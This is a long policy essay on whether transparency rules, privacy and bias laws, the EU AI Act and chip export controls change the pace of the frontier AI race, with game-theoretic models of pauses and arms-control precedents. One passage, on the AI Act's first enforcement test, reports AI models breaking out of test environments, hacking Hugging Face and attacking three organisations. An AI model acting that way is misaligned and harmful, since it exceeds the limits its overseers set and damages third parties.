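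Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR could make pacing easier by tracking a lab's internal progress. For this to work, the lab's rivals have to learn what the evaluator finds. An evaluator that reports only to the lab, or to a government that keeps the report secret, may improve safety but gives rivals no reason to trust the lab.

An evaluator could confirm that a lab has kept to an agreed pace without publishing the lab's test scores or methods. Rivals would then know if someone broke the agreement, but they wouldn't learn how close they were to the leader or how to copy its work. This seems the most promising form of transparency for slowing a race, but it requires an agreed pace, which American labs don't have yet.

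### Has disclosure changed anyone's speed?

There is no clear evidence that transparency has either calmed the race or sped it up. The best-documented case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and his company soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted cybersecurity users access to its models.

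Ding notes that OpenAI's programme had existed since February and that public records can't show whether the warning changed the company's release schedule, so this may not have been a reaction, although it looks like one. Giving defenders more access is also different from rushing to build a stronger model. And because Anthropic published test results along with the warning, we can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the news about capabilities.

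There is better evidence that labs respond to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a focused effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's first reasoning model fits this pattern. Both cases suggest that a safety disclosure that also reveals progress could redirect a rival's work, though neither case began with a safety disclosure.

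Evidence that disclosure slows labs down is weaker. OpenAI's September pause came after a security problem at the company, and no disclosure rule required it. SB 53 took effect for all the leading American labs on the same date, so there is no similar lab outside the law to compare them with.

Ding suggests comparing what a rival does after a warning with the computing and release plans it made beforehand. Those plans are usually confidential, but embedded evaluators could see them.

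## Do privacy and bias rules change who competes and how fast?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. Several newer laws try to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Lawmakers did not write privacy and anti-discrimination laws with AI races in mind, but these laws impose costs on developers that could affect who competes or how fast they go.

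A rule can restrict the data a lab trains on. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, so a lab that wants to train on Europeans' posts may have to wait or use other text. A rule can also delay a release, because a developer that expects objections may change the product first or launch it in other countries. Finally, rules can add fixed costs, such as legal advice and a data protection officer, which large firms can bear more easily. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium businesses and $70 million for large ones, which is about 40 times as much for firms that may have thousands of times the revenue.

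Fixed costs mostly affect who competes. A lab has to pay its data protection officer whether it releases a model in March or in June, so the expense gives it no reason to wait. Fixed costs could still slow a race, but only if they drove out a company near the frontier. In the models by Gan and by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer competitors generally leads to less haste.

### Websites and apps after the GDPR

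In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software to repeatedly visit more than 27,000 popular websites between May and December 2018 and record which outside vendors each site used for jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and 15 percent fewer a week later. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

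The researchers found that this didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent. Websites themselves chose the large vendors, perhaps because they trusted those vendors to comply or thought their products were better. Businesses that buy access to AI models could behave the same way.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. It is hard to tell whether the effect wore off, because nearly every site with European visitors had to follow the GDPR, which left the study without a clean control group. Vendor use had also been growing before the law took effect. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have relaxed their compliance when they noticed.

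The effect on apps looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and cut the arrival of new ones by 47 percent. In the paper's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

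The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. A rule that discourages marginal projects therefore also keeps some successful apps from being built.

This study had no clean control group either. The number of new apps began to fall in 2017, before the law took effect, which the researchers attribute to developers preparing for it. They also argue that Google's policies are unlikely to be the cause, because Apple's store had a similar decline. But Apple began rejecting apps made from commercial templates in 2017, which could explain part of the decline in its store.

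A million-dollar compliance bill can easily force a small app to shut down, but it would hardly matter to a lab that spends billions on computing. Neither study is therefore a good guide to how these rules affect frontier labs.

### Computing costs and AI firms

Demirer and colleagues studied companies a little more like AI labs, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the American firms, after adjusting for earlier differences between them. According to the researchers' model, the law had the same effect as a 22 percent rise in the cost of data.

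Total production costs rose much less, by between 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software. Data made up only 23 percent of firms' combined spending on data and computing. If a lab spent $1 billion on a model, including $50 million on data, a 22 percent increase in the cost of data would add $11 million, or about 1 percent, to the total.

The cost of data also rose less for larger firms and for firms that relied more on computing, and frontier labs fit both descriptions. However, the study excluded multinational companies and measured operating costs rather than innovation.

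Studies of GDPR's effects on companies have had mixed findings. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2020) found in *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* that AI startups with European customers were more likely than others to create a position for GDPR work or move resources to it. The trade publication AdExchanger describes a study co-authored by the economist Liad Wagman in which total venture investment in European companies stayed flat from 2017 to 2018, while investment in American and other companies grew by 50 percent. European startups that focused on privacy and security attracted more money, so the law also created some business.

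The most direct study of AI innovation, *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025), counted US AI patents from inventors in 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. After 2011, countries covered by the GDPR produced 10.8 percent fewer AI patents a year than the study's comparison suggested they otherwise would have.

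I would be cautious about blaming the GDPR for this gap. The researchers chose 2011 because the EU restarted its privacy reform then, but the law didn't pass until 2016. The comparison group includes the United States, where AI research grew quickly after 2012 for reasons unrelated to European privacy law. In the study's favour, the two groups had followed similar trends before 2011, and the result held when the researchers used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date. But Yoon and colleagues also cite Frey and Presidente, who found that companies responded to the GDPR by spending more on research and filing more patents.

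### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The best-known case of a privacy regulator stopping an AI product is in Italy. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (2023), the lawyer Etienne Wery criticised the Garante's decision as rushed and poorly reasoned.

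The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected users in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), comparing the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased. The study shows how quickly users adapted, but it didn't measure the effect on OpenAI's research. The company could keep training models and selling them almost everywhere else.

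The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that one of the violations was training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The fine was only about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time.

OpenAI didn't have to pay the fine from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court ruled only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European base when the investigation began,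 but it had opened one in Ireland by the time the Garante decided the case.

The Garante has since fined smaller chatbot companies. In July 2026, for example, it fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000 for problems including inadequate privacy information and weak protection of minors, the news agency Radiocor reported. These violations concerned how the company ran its service, so correcting them need not slow the development of new models.

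In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante (2025) called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. DeepSeek's app was no longer available in Italian app stores, but according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the web version still worked. Anyone could also download the weights of DeepSeek's reasoning model and run it without sending data to the company. DeepSeek released improved models in March and May 2025, so if the order slowed its research, the effect wasn't obvious.

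### Has privacy law slowed frontier training?

A privacy rule more clearly changed what went into Meta's models. In June 2024, Meta postponed a plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults, at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It started using the posts in May 2025. During those 11 months, Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, two generations of its main model. Training without the posts may have made the models worse at European languages, but the delay didn't stop Meta from building them.

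Privacy law would matter more if personal data became the main limit on progress, or if regulators ordered labs to destroy models trained on unlawfully collected data. A lab that risked losing a finished model would have good reason to check its data first, which could delay training. No European regulator has ordered this for a frontier model.

No study measures whether the GDPR has changed the pace of frontier training, or whether it has made labs more or less willing to cut corners to stay ahead. The research covers websites, apps, cloud use, investment and patents, mostly from before ChatGPT. My guess from that evidence and the cases above is that the effect on pace has been small.

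### Rules against biased decisions

Laws against algorithmic bias affect the race less directly, because they mostly cover the use of finished systems. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

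The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

Few employers appear to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

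Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller reported that New York City's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. A law that many employers can ignore is unlikely to affect the vendors that sell hiring tools, let alone the labs whose models those vendors may use.

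Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. The state delayed the law from February to June 2026. Musk's xAI sued in April, and on 14 May Colorado repealed and replaced the act (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026)). California's new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

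Even that date may have little effect at first. Enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains that this promise isn't binding and that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

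The EU is also postponing its rules. Its AI Act classifies uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking as "high-risk", and requires providers of these systems to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to one. The duties would apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

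These duties generally apply to the company that turns a model into a hiring or lending product, while separate parts of the AI Act cover general-purpose models. The duties could still affect labs through their customers. A company that builds a hiring tool may need test results and documentation from the lab whose model it uses, and might choose a lab that can provide them. But the lab can prepare that documentation after training, or forbid customers to use its model for hiring, and neither would slow work on its next model. As with the GDPR, no study measures the effect of any of these laws on racing.

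### Do these rules protect incumbents?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, an idea known as regulatory capture. If this holds for AI, established labs could use safety or privacy rules to keep competitors out.

The best evidence that privacy rules favor large firms comes from the GDPR. It made the web vendor market more concentrated, at least for a time, and raised the cost of data less for large firms than for smaller ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Frey and Presidente's finding that the law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden.

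This shows that a rule can help large firms, but not that large firms designed it to do so. Google, Meta and the French lab Mistral all asked the EU to delay the AI Act, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They would have had little reason to ask for a delay if they expected the law to protect them from competition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that companies' accounts include the costs of privacy rules but not the benefits to the public, so studies based on those accounts are incomplete.

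Regulation is probably not the main reason Europe has so few leading AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) summarises the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that digital rules can be expensive for small firms but other differences matter far more. Europe has smaller and more fragmented capital markets, harsher bankruptcy rules, less flexible labour markets and more restrictive immigration policies, none of which would change if the GDPR were weakened.

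Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. The GDPR applies to millions of organisations of every size, so its fixed costs are a serious problem for small ones. California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to companies above a revenue threshold, which protects small startups from the cost of those duties. But such a threshold can also exempt a new lab that has raised billions from investors and sells very little. SB 53's compute threshold would cover that lab, though only for the lighter duties.

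Exempting smaller labs from a rule doesn't remove every advantage of being large. Websites favoured big vendors after the GDPR, and a bank or hospital might likewise prefer a lab that already meets the strictest rules. Smaller labs might then have to comply anyway to win customers, and pay the costs the exemption was supposed to spare them.

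## What happens when one country regulates and its rivals do not?

A government that regulates AI on its own has little power over foreign developers. Some people therefore expect strict rules to drive AI work abroad or let a rival take the lead. Others expect a large market's rules to spread, because companies would rather build one product for everyone than a separate version for each country. Anu Bradford named this spread the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU makes most of its laws.

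### When do rules spread?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies outside the EU choose to follow its rules, from a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws. For example, after the EU voted to require USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple put them on new iPhones worldwide.

Training a frontier model costs so much that a lab is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If European law required safer training, customers everywhere would probably get the safer model. But a lab can switch off a feature for European users at very little cost, so a rule about how people may use a model need not affect users elsewhere.

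A lab can also give up the European market. Suppose Europe provides 20 percent of a lab's expected earnings. In Gan's model of three competing labs, a lab that waits alone for a month loses about 2.75 percent of its expected earnings. At that rate, the lab would do better to leave Europe than to wait more than about seven months. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the EU can get labs to do tests and paperwork much more easily than it can get them to accept a long delay.

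If all the leading labs stayed, a European limit on speed would work like a common rule, and none would fall behind. Each would still be tempted to leave to pull ahead of the others.

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so a lab can't escape it by moving its headquarters abroad. A law that limited training within a country's borders would be easier to escape, if the lab could find enough chips and electricity elsewhere.

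### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They cover the leading American labs, while the United States, according to eTrade for all, has no federal AI law. The duties depend mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
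| More than 10^23 operations | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| More than 10^25 operations | Also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |

The higher threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. A lab has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. The lab can then argue that the model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

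None of these duties directly limits how fast labs develop models. A lab has to assess the risks of its next model but doesn't need a licence to train it.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can demand to evaluate a model before its European release and restrict access to the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, it can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing to hand over information is enough for a fine.

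Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. A lab might prefer to pay that fine if it thought a month's delay could lose it the lead. Losing the European market would hurt much more, but a regulator needs evidence and staff to make that threat credible. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

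### The first enforcement test

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

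*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies may have a good defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before the developer places them on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The European Commission supports this reading in its guidance, which says that systemic risks can stem from a model's development. But the guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would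 make the final decision.

This dispute matters more for the race than the size of the fines. Labs compete to build the next model inside their own data centres, often months before customers see it. If the Act covers that work, the Commission could require safeguards that slow it down. Otherwise, the Act can do little about a model until its developer puts it on the European market.

### Have labs changed their releases or training?

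Companies often blame European rules when a product arrives late. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest EU rate, about 26 percent.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. Only once did Europe get a model late while it was the highest-ranked, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus there through its web app. European developers could build applications with the model from the same day as American developers.

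Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. This is good evidence that the Act's duties, in their first ten months, didn't drive the leading models out of Europe. The data end before enforcement begins in August, so they can't show what effect it will have.

American rules caused the more dramatic interruption this year. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to take Claude Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, offline worldwide three days after Fable's release, citing a claimed way around the model's safeguards. The country where a lab is based can evidently stop a release everywhere, while the EU had to ask for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June.

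There is also some sign of the de jure Brussels effect. California requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both laws resemble parts of the EU's rules, though this doesn't prove that the states copied them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had already enacted much of what Amodei proposed in September.

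A country that regulates can also come under pressure to relax its rules. The EU weakened or delayed parts of the Act after businesses and policymakers complained that it made European companies less competitive, as *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* describes. The changes did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but using those powers against American labs could lead to tariffs. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

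No public evidence shows that the Act has changed how fast a lab trains its models. The labs have mostly accepted the European rules and stayed, which fits the Brussels effect. But the rules have not yet required them to give up much, so this is a weaker test of the effect than a limit on internal research would be.

### The argument for staying ahead

If a law slowed American labs, Chinese labs could keep going, a problem the AI Act doesn't raise. People who want the United States to stay ahead argue that American restraint would then leave the same technology in the hands of a government they trust less.

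Amodei makes this argument even though he wants to slow down. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also thinks the danger depends heavily on who builds AI and how carefully. Well-built systems would be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones, so a careful leader could protect others as well as itself. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

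This is an argument against slowing down by more than the lead allows. It doesn't justify going as fast as possible, since a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. How much it can use depends on how quickly the follower would catch up.

### How long can a leader pause?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

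Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower gains 16.6 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.2 from diffusion, so it is about six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap. Halfway there, diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to catch up instead of six.

In general, if own research adds *a* points a month and diffusion closes a share δ of a gap of *G* points, catching a halted leader takes

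ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

In Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculated how much diffusion they would require. If the lag were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, diffusion's share under the simple formula would be 58 percent instead of about 80.

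The real lead may also be shorter than the one in the example. Moonshot's best public model was about three months behind the frontier in early December. With the same mix of copying and research, a three-month lead would allow a pause of only about six months. But unreleased American models could make the true lead longer.

A leader can slow down without stopping and still stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, this takes only about 0.85 percent of the leader's compute. Three domestic labs under a common rule would choose 0.06 percent, which is too little, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

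### When domestic limits raise global risk

Gan then compares ways of slowing the leader while the follower keeps racing. The scenario covers the takeoff period from Gan's earlier model, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes, while in the last column it continues until both have.

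| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Devotes 5% of compute to capability and 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

The risk ceiling and the rule about older models reduce the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. But they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level with less safety research. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the chance of catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

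Amodei proposes that a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research, which would work similarly to the rule about older models. Gan's result suggests spreading a slowdown over the whole period instead of saving it for the end. It doesn't show that Amodei's proposal would backfire, because the effect depends on the length of the wait and the size of the lead.

These results come from one scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates for the United States and China. The follower in the model races regardless of what the leader does. A real government might slow down if its rival did, particularly if it had entered the race out of fear. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no Chinese crash programme for AGI, which makes it pessimistic to assume that the follower always races.

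The last column weakens the argument for staying ahead. If the follower's systems remain dangerous after the leader has finished, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 99 percent even when the leader races and wins. Winning helps much more if the winner can make everyone else's AI safe, perhaps with the defensive systems Amodei has in mind. Sharing safety research would also help. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the chance in the last column is 94 percent, but it falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances.

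### Do chip controls buy time for caution?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese labs could still rent these chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

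Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it tries to coordinate with China on safety. A longer lead would let American labs slow down for longer without losing it. Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much time such measures might provide.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
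| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| It copies the leader half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

Chip controls mainly affect the follower's own research, while better security at the leading labs would reduce copying. The changes in the table differ in size, which makes security look more effective. In the simple version of the model, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's own research or its copying adds the same 0.6 months.

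The controls may do more than these figures suggest. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. The new rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

When the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.8 percentage points, and 3.7 of those points come from the leader using its longer lead to pause for longer. If American labs use the time to race each other instead, most of the benefit disappears. The White House Accord doesn't limit their speed, so current policy gives them a longer lead without requiring them to use any of that time for safety.

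Critics worry that the controls make China more determined to compete. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a captive market at home. But they can't be the only reason for China's chip programme, because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015.

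A more self-reliant China would have less need to copy American labs. If its labs stayed six months behind but diffusion supplied only 41 percent of their progress instead of 81, they would catch a halted leader in 7.6 months instead of 12. The leader would lose 4.4 months, more than three times what it gains in the table when the follower's research capacity grows half as fast. Building a chip industry that strong would take years, so controls probably gain the leader the most time early on.

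Chip controls are therefore strongest as a safety measure if the United States also slows its own labs while it leads. Without such a limit, the controls may still serve American economic or military aims, but they give China a reason to speed up without giving American labs any new reason to wait.

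## What do past arms races and arms treaties show?

A country can safely slow its own labs only while its lead lasts. To slow down for longer, it needs its rival to slow down too. The closest precedents for a mutual slowdown are treaties in which enemies limited their weapons.

### Why enemies arm, and why they sometimes stop

In a security dilemma, the weapons that a state buys to protect itself make its neighbours less secure, so they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem in 1978. He argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because a state that wants only safety then has to arm as an aggressor would.

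Offensive and defensive AI look very similar. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and a rival can't tell from outside which use its owner intends. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier overall, since defenders who find a flaw first can fix it.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Both sides may have an interest in avoiding a war that neither intends, limiting the damage if one comes, and spending less on preparing for war.

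Governments usually also have more selfish aims. John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that policymakers have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage all at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In *What History Can Teach* (2020), Cameron argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance. An AI agreement might likewise appeal more to the United States and China if it held back everyone else.

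No world government can force two great powers to keep an agreement, but each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to stop complying itself. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 4 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, and 2 if both race. Suppose they play once a year, and once either side cheats, both race in every later year. A side that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in each year after that. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ). Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if δ is below one-third, so an agreement is easier to enforce when both sides give more weight to the future.

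But a long future can also make an agreement harder to reach, as the political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998. Suppose one deal gives A 4.5 a year and B 3.5, and another does the reverse. If A rejects its worse deal for a year, it gets 2 instead of 3.5 and so loses 1.5. If B then gives in, A gains 1 in every later year. With δ at 0.9, those gains are worth 9, so a one-in-six chance that B will give in is enough to justify waiting. B can reason the same way, and the race continues while they bargain.

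A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years has less reason to hold out for better terms in an agreement, but the threat of a renewed race also does less to stop it from cheating.

### Why is arms control so rare?

In principle, two rivals could agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why they seldom do. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

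In Coe and Vaynman's model, country A offers country B better terms in their disputes if B doesn't build a new weapon. The deal can hold only if A is likely enough to catch B cheating.

Suppose a successful weapon is worth 50 to B, each attempt costs 2, and an attempt has a 20 percent chance of succeeding before A can react. An attempt then gains B 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 on average. The deal is worth 20 to B. B loses this benefit if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if A detects a failed attempt. If A detects a share τ of failed attempts, B loses (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 20 on average. This loss is at least as large as the gain of 8 if τ is at least 25 percent, so B then keeps the deal.

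In general, if an attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, the weapon is worth *G* and the deal is worth *S*, B complies when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

This leaves out the discounting of future payoffs, which is small over a short period. A has to monitor B much more closely if B can build the weapon quickly. For example, if the chance of success doubles to 40 percent and nothing else changes, A has to detect 83 percent of failed attempts instead of 25 percent.

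The deal must also be safe for B. Inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where B's other forces are and how to defeat them. If they learn enough, A does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The table continues the invented example.

| Access that B allows | Share of failed attempts A detects | A's gain from attacking instead of keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| None, so A relies on satellites and spies | 20% | −10 |
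| Inspectors at known weapons factories | 60% | −5 |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95% | +5 |

If A needs to detect 25 percent of failed attempts, factory inspections are enough, and A has no reason to attack. If it needs to detect 83 percent, only unlimited access is enough, but A would use what it learned to attack, so B refuses and there is no deal.

In the model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing of military use, no matter how tempting the weapon was. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off after B cheated than if they had never made a deal. Coe and Vaynman get similar results in an appendix, using a version of the model in which both countries can arm.

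Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to a security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding something.

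Coe and Vaynman also study the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together, the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The documents they cite are good evidence that officials worried about what inspections would reveal, but it is harder to show that this worry was the main obstacle each time.

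In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) instead blames opposed aims, arguing that the United States wants to preserve the international order while its rivals want to overturn it. Coe and Vaynman's model already allows for conflicting aims, and in their model good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. But monitoring works only if a country acts on the violations it finds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Trachtenberg's article, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

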